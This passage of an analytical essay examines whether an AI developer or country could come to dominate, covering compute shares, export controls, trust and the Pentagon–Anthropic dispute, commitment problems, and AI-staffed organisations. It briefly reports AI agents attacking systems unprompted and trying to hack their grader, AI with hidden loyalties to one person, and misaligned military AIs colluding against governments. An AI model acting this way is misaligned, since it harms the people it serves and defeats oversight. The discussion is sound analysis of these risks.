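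Trading partners also have some power over the leader. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, could demand a large share of the profits for its help, or wait six months and work with the second-placed AI developer. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, hire its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubts that stealing the data would work, because ASML keeps important information offline and in its employees' heads. He thinks building the machines without ASML's help would take many months. Most other goods have many producers, so an embargo on minerals or ordinary machinery would fail if a few sellers broke it.

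Foreign investors could also buy shares in the leading AI companies early and receive part of the profits however large the companies grew. They would share the income without gaining control, and the companies' home government could tax or confiscate their shares.

Davidson did a rough calculation for a single company. The world's physical capital, such as buildings and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of self-replicating machinery and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, passing $400 trillion would take nearly nine years, and a competitor would probably have equally good AI long before then. A company would find it easier than a country, though, to refuse sales that helped its rivals. Davidson originally thought a company was unlikely to outgrow the world. After the exchange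 with Kokotajlo, he considered it more plausible but would still bet against it.

### What economic size buys

A larger economy can pay for more soldiers, weapons and research, and can offer other countries more in return for their support. Automation would strengthen the link between industry and military power. Binder points out that a state with few people but an autonomous industrial base could field far more firepower than a populous state without one.

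Output alone is a poor measure of strength. China probably produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and Britain around a twentieth, yet Britain won the First Opium War two decades later with better ships and guns. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss the idea that having twice a rival's output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, since economies have taken roughly that long to double. That inference holds only if the extra output comes from better technology. In Binder's calculation, an economy can double many times by building more of the same machines, which gives it more weapons but not better ones.

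Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between economic size and power over other countries. The US economy is roughly 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dictate to either. Davidson replies that an economic lead as large as the one he describes would bring a technological lead that might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. He admits that this is more speculative, and his essay leaves military questions aside. Kokotajlo accepts that a country that had outgrown the rest of the world would at some point have to take control of territory or of resources in space to stop other countries from eventually catching up.

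## Chips, money and energy as barriers to rivals

To compete with OpenAI, a rival that knew all its methods would still need the equivalent of more than a million advanced chips, the data centres and electricity to run them, and tens of billions of dollars a year. Very few organisations can afford this, so hardware and money could protect a leader even if rivals learn its methods.

### What it costs to stay in front

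A frontier developer uses compute to train its final models, to run the experiments that show how to train them, and to serve its customers. The final training run is a small part of the bill. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. By comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in total on cloud compute in 2025 and plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

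Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and half to serving customers. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments. If the same was true in 2025, OpenAI's final training runs that year cost less than $4 billion in total. A rival that can pay for only one big run therefore has a fraction of what it needs, unless it can copy what the leader learned from its experiments.

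The leading company can also raise money on better terms. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, beating the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This record covers only initial proceeds, and SpaceX's total later reached $85.7 billion when its banks used an option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so it had to sell only about 5% of its equity. A rival worth a tenth as much would have to sell more than half of its equity to raise the same sum. Anthropic's value rose to about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day's trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

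Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Governments pay for little of this. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts US federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and private American investment in AI at over $109 billion in 2024. A government that wanted its own frontier project would need a military-scale budget or would have to take over companies' resources.

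### Who has the compute

Estimates of who has the world's AI compute differ because researchers count different things. Most estimates use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first sold in 2022) with the same peak speed. This unit ignores memory and software, so it probably makes Chinese chips look better than they are in practice.

| What researchers counted | Period | Shares |
|---|---|---|
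| Chips each company owns, from sales figures and company accounts | End of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle 71%, including about 25% for Google; all Chinese companies just over 5% |
| Compute reaching each country, from customs and production records | Since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% |
| The same, new compute only | First half of 2026 | United States 78% |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers in each country | March 2025 | United States about 75%, China about 15% |

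The company shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a follow-up. The long-run national shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The early 2026 figure is also Epoch AI's, as reported by 何 (2026) in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The last row, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), is the least reliable because its data cover only 10–20% of world capacity.

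The 5% for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate raises China's share to about 9%. None of these figures includes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Many owners of AI chips rent them out. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, while Google owns far more than its AI lab, Google DeepMind, needs. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million, and SpaceXAI, the AI developer inside Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.62 million. The margins of error are wide enough that DeepMind may have used the most. Together these five probably used less than half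 of the world's AI compute. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

Compute is much more concentrated by country than by developer. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic, whereas the United States has received about seven times as much as China.

### From lithography machines to power stations

Turning a chip design into a working data centre depends on several near-monopolies. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, a step that joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory. This memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

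Any of these companies could cripple a developer that depended on it, but their governments decide who they may sell to. The Netherlands, under American pressure, has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. China can retaliate. It has some 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption of the chip supply, though a war over Taiwan would hurt both countries.

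A country that lost access to these suppliers could not quickly replace them. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, but its first Arizona factory, announced in May 2020, did not begin volume production until the end of 2024. China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Data centres are much faster to build. xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025. A rich follower can therefore catch up in data centres fairly quickly if someone will sell it chips.

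China seems to be in a better position than the United States on electricity. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, concludes that China already has the power supply it needs to do without American technology. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on Chinese data centres that are empty but "fully powered". In the United States, local opposition could slow data centre construction. Herbst's *Fourteen to One* (2026) reports that voters in ten states considered 41 data centre measures in November 2026, and that the industry had won only one by the day after the vote.

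*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, treats chips, electricity, water and skilled staff as separate limits that take different amounts of time to ease. A country with plenty of chips can stall because it lacks the electricity to run them. China today has the opposite problem, with enough electricity but too few chips. That looks harder to solve, because building chip factories takes much more specialised knowledge than building power stations.

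### What export controls have done to China

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies still had to wait several months to order the chip, and could then do so only for certain institutions and uses. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, notes that in May 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries.

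The strongest evidence that the controls work is the weakness of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are about seven times as powerful on paper, so the total computing power of Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Without ASML's best machines, Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Memory is currently an even tighter limit. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and with Chinese memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

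Advanced chips still reach China despite the export controls, and smuggled chips may make up a third of the country's compute. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. These chipmakers delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is leading a network of over 2,000 companies that aims to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the whole chip supply chain by 2028.

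Another objection, from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is that China only needs enough chips for one developer to match the leading American ones, not enough to match America's total. This was more plausible when the largest American clusters had about 100,000 chips. At the end of 2025, China's entire stock was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, including the middle estimate for smuggling, so one Chinese developer would have needed nearly all of it to match OpenAI. The CSIS analysis also projects that a single frontier training run will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue.

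Not all of the gap is due to the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Still, the controls have probably kept China's compute well below what it would otherwise be, especially by denying China the best chips. Chinese models have nonetheless trailed by no more than about seven or eight months, partly because distillation and published research save compute.

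### Will the market shrink to one company?

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined why AI might end up in very few hands. They found that AI development has large economies of scale, because a developer pays for research and training once, however many customers it has. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on research and training and $8 billion on serving customers, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. A rival with equally good models but a tenth as many customers spends the same $8 billion on research and training and $0.8 billion on serving customers, so its cost per customer is 5.5 times as high. There are also economies of scope, since one model can write software, answer legal questions and summarise research.

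Korinek and Vipra saw two main threats to competition. The market could "tip" towards one company if an early lead brought in revenue and users that helped it improve its models further. A company that controlled one stage of production could also use it to gain an advantage at another. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres, develops models and has a search engine that can use them. It also rents compute to Anthropic, a direct competitor. If chips ran short, Google could serve its own researchers first, but cutting Anthropic off would lose it a great deal of revenue.

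Competition has been fierce so far, as Korinek and Vipra also found in 2024. Cottier and colleagues reported in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. The developer with the most compute has not stayed safely ahead either. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

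SpaceX had some of the largest data centres in the world, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, as Epoch AI reports. Owning the chips did not give SpaceX the best models, and Anthropic could lead while renting them. The deal also shows how the market could become more concentrated, because a developer with better models can earn more from each chip and so outbid others for compute.

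Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry does. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion. This seems possible only if AI is already greatly speeding up economic growth.

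### How the barrier can fail

Investors could stop funding AI. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and The Straits Times reported that investors were worried about volatile markets and a possible AI bubble when Anthropic went public that November. The company still raised a record sum, which suggests that a slump may hurt weaker developers first and leave the leaders further ahead. But its shares fell 8.5% on their second day, and a longer slump could reach the leaders too. The big cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on the build-out. Herbst cites a Federal Reserve report that puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion. If lenders withdrew, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less other income to rely on than Google, which has its advertising business.

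Hardware also loses relative value quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old. A company with 25% of the world's compute that stopped buying chips would have 10% after one year and 4% after two. The same growth helps newcomers catch up. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 it had about half as much compute as Anthropic.

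Better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. A rival with less money could then build today's best model, but three years late. The leader can use the same algorithms on many more chips, so efficiency gains threaten its lead mainly if extra compute stops bringing much improvement, or if customers no longer need anything better.

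A government or a supplier could cut the leader off. During a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though the US military was using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal sees this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to move. Just over 60 sites account for about 27% of the world's AI compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*), and Clancy and Naugle note that Iran has already used drones against data centres.

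If these barriers fail to protect a company's lead, the most likely reason is that several rivals are equally rich. The cost of developing frontier AI excludes universities, start-ups and most governments, but not Google, Meta or Microsoft. No country currently matches the United States in compute, since China would have to pool almost all its chips to match one American developer. But America's compute belongs to competing companies, and none of them is close to outbidding all the others. A single project could control most of that compute only if the companies merged or the government made them work together.

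## How trust gives an AI developer power, and how it is lost

A rival with as many chips as the leading developer could build an equally good model and still struggle to win the leader's customers, who already trust the leader with their data and work. Trust gives a developer power partly because customers come to rely on the developer and then find it hard to leave. People who trust a developer also believe its promises, so they see less reason to resist it.

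Reliance tends to grow in stages. A company might first let an AI system read its documents, then connect it to its databases, and finally let it make payments or change software without asking. Staff rebuild their work around the system. Someone who only asks a chatbot questions can change provider in minutes, but this company has to test a replacement, connect it to everything the old system used, and find out what new mistakes it makes.

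Ordinary customers show little sign of being tied to one developer. Anthropic's jump in revenue in early 2026 suggests that buyers can adopt a better product quickly, though much of the increase may have been new spending rather than spending moved from competitors.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The US military had adopted Claude much more extensively than most customers. By early 2026 it had built Claude into many of its systems, including Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude sorted and analysed intelligence. PBS reported that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. According to Fortune (2026), it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical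 capability.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic. He allowed six months for the move to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI then announced its own deal with the military, CBS News reported.

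The Pentagon needed more than the six months allowed to stop using Claude. In September it was still moving classified work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It had stopped using Claude by early October, more than a month late. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. However, according to the headline of Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), nobody had explained the delay. In the meantime the Pentagon had expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

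The Pentagon had built Claude into its intelligence systems and needed about seven months to replace it. The switch was slow and presumably expensive, but the Pentagon still left, largely because other companies had models that were nearly as good. Faster progress would make such a switch much harder. If AI research ran ten times faster, the old supplier could make as much progress in those seven months as it would in nearly six years at today's pace.

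The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In a separate case in September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority found that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge replied that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

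Anthropic lost the Pentagon's trust by keeping limits that may have made other people trust it more. PBS noted in February that the company could afford to lose its Pentagon contract.

### Who gets protected first

A developer also gains power by choosing whom to trust. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. In its June review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

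Releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers too, so the restriction was probably sensible. But it meant a private company chose which organisations could strengthen their defences first. Governments have usually made such decisions, for example when a vaccine is scarce.

Anthropic did not keep this power for long. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders also benefited whenever a chosen organisation repaired software that they used. Repairs, rather than access to the model, may have been the main limit on protection. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers but that still needed repair.

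If Anthropic had been three years ahead of its rivals, it could have kept choosing for three years. The same would apply to a cure or a weapon that only one developer's AI could produce.

### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

Cotra expects people to need AI for protection from AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch software flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect fraud by AI, and ordinary people may need it to filter out propaganda. Eventually every country's armed forces could depend on AI.

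As long as several developers have similar systems, customers can use one company's AI to check another's. That safeguard would disappear if one company got so far ahead that no other AI could detect or resist what its AI did. In Cotra's example, society might have to rely on Claude for protection from Claude. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, a government that used it would be much like one staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons.

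Models bought from several suppliers could still share a flaw, because developers train them in broadly similar ways. Cotra worries that misaligned systems running the American and Chinese militaries might even cooperate against both governments.

Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise. An outside body would have to check that companies follow both rules. The sales rule conflicts with Project Glasswing, because Anthropic would have had to sell Mythos Preview to everyone or stop using it itself. Rivals could also distil each new model as soon as it went on sale. That would shrink the leader's advantage, which might improve the balance of power but would also spread dangerous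 abilities faster.

Cotra's rule on obeying the law would protect a government from a company better than it would protect citizens from a government. One of Cotra's readers, Linch, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and that the executive branch would decide what the models should aim for. A government that controlled both the models and the interpretation of the law could satisfy the rule and still abuse its power.

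### Why a future winner's promises are hard to believe

A company or country about to become much stronger might try to reassure others by promising not to abuse its position. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why such a promise can fail even when both sides would gain from it.

Suppose states A and B are dividing territory worth 100 points. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 points in the war, so each can expect 40. In a few years, A will be strong enough to have a 90% chance of winning. B could then expect 0 points from a war (10 minus the 10 lost in fighting), so A will be able to demand almost all the territory.

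A could promise today to leave B with 45 points for good. A would keep 55, and both would do better than by fighting. But once A is strong it will gain by breaking the promise, so B has reason to attack now, while it still has an even chance of winning. This is a *commitment problem*, because A has no way to bind its later self. Better information would not solve it, since B already understands the situation correctly.

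### What could reassure a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this problem to the United States. Other countries might fear that it will use AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage and then threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". They doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but fear of it could be enough to provoke a preventive war. They ask how the United States could show that it would not trample anyone even if it could.

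One difficulty is that penalties deter a country less as it grows stronger. A trillion-dollar fine would matter a great deal to the United States today, but perhaps not after AI had multiplied its economy. Another is that intentions change. Voters may choose a different president, or the same president may become more aggressive once domination is possible.

Spending money to show goodwill does not help much. An aggressive state would pay as well, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war before it becomes dominant. A penalty for breaking the promise can work better. If an aggressive leader would gain V from trampling its rival, and breaking its promise would cost it m, it keeps the promise only if

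m ≥ V

In the basic version of Patell and Guest's model, peaceful and aggressive leaders would both make this promise, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's character from it. The rival doesn't need to know the leader's character if the penalty is large enough, but it may not be, because V could be the value of dominating the world.

They consider measures that range from ordinary diplomacy to technology that nobody has built:

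| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Breaking them would damage the country's reputation | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | The president would find it harder to attack alone | A short attack by autonomous weapons might fall outside the legal definition of war |
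| AI trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | It would refuse to help with trampling | Developers can't make refusals reliable, and rivals can't rule out secret models |
| Chips in escrow | The United States would keep many chips in a country it didn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked | It might seize them back by force |
| Active shields | The weapons could fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors |
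| Automatic degradation | A first strike would trigger damage to important American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres | A false alarm could be disastrous |

Training AI to respect sovereignty raises a further problem, because AI models may help build their successors. The United States would have to guarantee that a model that refused to help trample sovereignty would not help build one that would. A rule that survived every generation would also be very hard to remove if it proved to be a mistake.

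Patell and Guest conclude that no single measure would be enough. Even several measures together might fail without technical breakthroughs if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to trample that rival. Patell and Guest are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure.

In the model, the rival loses c if it fights a preventive war and a larger amount, V_B, if it is trampled. It should therefore attack if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above c / V_B. If c is 40 and V_B is 100, the threshold is 40%. A rival will then attack if it is certain the United States will gain the advantage and thinks there is a 50% chance the United States would use it. Now suppose the rival still believes that 50% figure, but thinks there is only a 60% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60% chance that the United States would get it. The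 overall chance of being trampled falls to 18%, well below the threshold.

In that result, much of the reassurance comes from doubt about AI. If progress removes that doubt, the United States will need much stronger commitments just when it has most to gain from breaking them. The measures can also backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons programmes might convince rivals that the weapons are close. However, the commitments may not have to be permanent. A rival that expects to catch up in five years needs protection only until then.

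### A six-week delay

AI companies are in a similar position when they make promises to the public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow down. On 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

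Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably slightly too low. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic may give up some of its commercial lead by delaying one training run, but it isn't stopping its research.

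Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland thinks this would matter more if the company did it throughout the transition to much more powerful AI. It would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate.

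Patell and Guest identify a weakness in treating costs paid up front as evidence of good intentions, and it applies to the delay. A company that planned to seize power later could also wait six weeks now. It is unclear whether waiting was even expensive, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a declared pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. A third pointed to the transfer of a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which may be a larger sacrifice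 than the pause.

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. He also admitted that Anthropic was "choosing what to include and omit" in its own reports, and Ball (2026) singled out that line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They could confirm that a training run had not started, but they could not stop Anthropic from changing its policy the following year.

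Amodei makes a larger promise, which is harder to check, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. Anthropic would judge for itself whether that point had come, possibly when it was closest to dominating the industry. Its record is only a limited guide to whether it would keep the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, and sometimes doesn't.

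### When trust fails

Competition makes it harder for AI developers to keep promises to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But competition also lets customers leave a company that breaks its word. A developer far ahead of the others could easily keep its promises, but it could also break them without losing many customers.

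Customers do not necessarily switch to a rival after a security incident. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other developers, including Anthropic. If all suppliers have the same problem, switching doesn't solve it, and people may demand tighter regulation instead. Investors still bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares a few months after it disclosed its own incidents.

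Hidden loyalties are more dangerous because there may be no incident to notice. An AI system secretly trained to serve one person could work well for years while its customers gave it more and more authority. By the time it acted against them, they might no longer be able to remove it. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups examines hidden loyalties in detail.

For now, trust seems to restrain AI developers more than it protects them from competition. The Pentagon found other suppliers within months, and Anthropic restricted its hacking model for only about two months before selling one of the same class. A company that disappoints its customers can lose them to a rival with a similar product. If one company got far enough ahead, customers who distrusted it would have no comparable alternative, and their reliance would help keep it in power. Outside evaluators and rules like Cotra's would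 therefore have to be working before then, while customers and governments could still credibly threaten to leave.

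## How AI workers change the limits on large organisations

Staff, like customers, can hold back a powerful organisation. They can refuse orders, look after their own interests or pass on bad information, and these problems get worse as the organisation grows. If AI systems did the staff's work, a company or government could become much larger, and its leaders would need the consent of far fewer people.

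### Why companies stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Large firms benefit from economies of scale, so something must limit their size.

Another economist, Oliver Williamson, argued that bureaucracy limits firm size in four ways. Employees of a large firm feel less committed to it. Its managers lose touch with the market and protect their own positions. The firm struggles to reward good work as strongly as a small firm can. Information gets distorted as it passes between layers of management. Canbäck (2002) tested this explanation in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*.

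The distortion compounds with each layer of management. Suppose every manager supervises ten people, and each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended. In a firm with 1,000 front-line workers, orders pass down three layers and 73% of the leader's intention survives. With a million workers, there are six layers and 53% survives. Managers can check the work more closely, but the checkers cost money and need checking too. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) uses a simulation in which communication changes over time, and conjectures that the leaders of every organisation eventually lose control of it and never regain it.

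### A company staffed by copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that AI could remove most of the cost of coordinating a large company. In a company of people, this cost rises faster than the number of employees. Ten people form 45 pairs who might disagree, while 100 people form 4,950. Dai attributes much of the cost to differences in what people want. Employees hide their mistakes, managers compete for promotion, and the company pays auditors to watch them. If every worker were a copy of one AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost disappear.

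The company could then keep growing to exploit its economies of scale, and Dai points out that some of these come from merging different industries. Suppose one monopolist makes batteries for $20 each and sells them to another, which puts one in each toy it sells at no further cost. Customers buy 100 − P toys at a price of P dollars. The battery maker earns most by charging $60 per battery, so the toy maker charges $80 per toy and sells 20. A merged firm would charge $60 per toy instead of $80 and sell 40, making $1,600 compared with the separate firms' combined $1,200.

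Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't run an entire economy. He thinks some countries might therefore nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AI, perhaps one that obeys a supreme leader. Such a country could outcompete any country that refused to do the same.

Sharing a goal doesn't solve every problem of scale. A copy working in a mine still knows things that a copy in the finance department doesn't. AI workers can exchange information much faster than people, but the person in charge can't read it all. If a million AI workers each wrote a one-page report every day, a chief executive who read 200 a day would see one in 5,000 and depend on AI summaries for the rest. Some of the distortion that Williamson described would shift to communication between the AI workforce and its human leader.

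Many separate, specialised systems might also outperform copies of one general system, because they would try more approaches and make different mistakes. Dai admits that history is a warning here, because theory misled many Western intellectuals into supporting central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake the West.

### Why rivals could do the same

Even if Dai is right about efficiency, his argument doesn't by itself explain why *one* country would win. If the United States and China have equally good AI, both can reorganise their economies around it and become richer, and the ratio between their economies may not change. Larger economies of scale therefore help one actor dominate mainly when it also has much better AI than the others.

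Differences in countries' willingness to use AI could have a similar effect. A democracy might have AI good enough to run its whole economy but refuse to use it that way, because its companies and citizens would have to give up control of their property. Dai expects such political resistance in some countries, and thinks they might fall behind. One reader asked him what would eliminate a less efficient country if nobody attacked it, since its voters might be content to be poorer and freer. Dai replied that it would gradually lose bargaining power. It could also reverse its decision after seeing a rival succeed, if the rival's lead wasn't already too large.

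### People who can refuse

Replacing workers with AI also changes who can stop a leader. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations helped turn the public against Nixon. Soldiers have often refused to join coups, and even dictators need officers, officials and taxpayers who cooperate.

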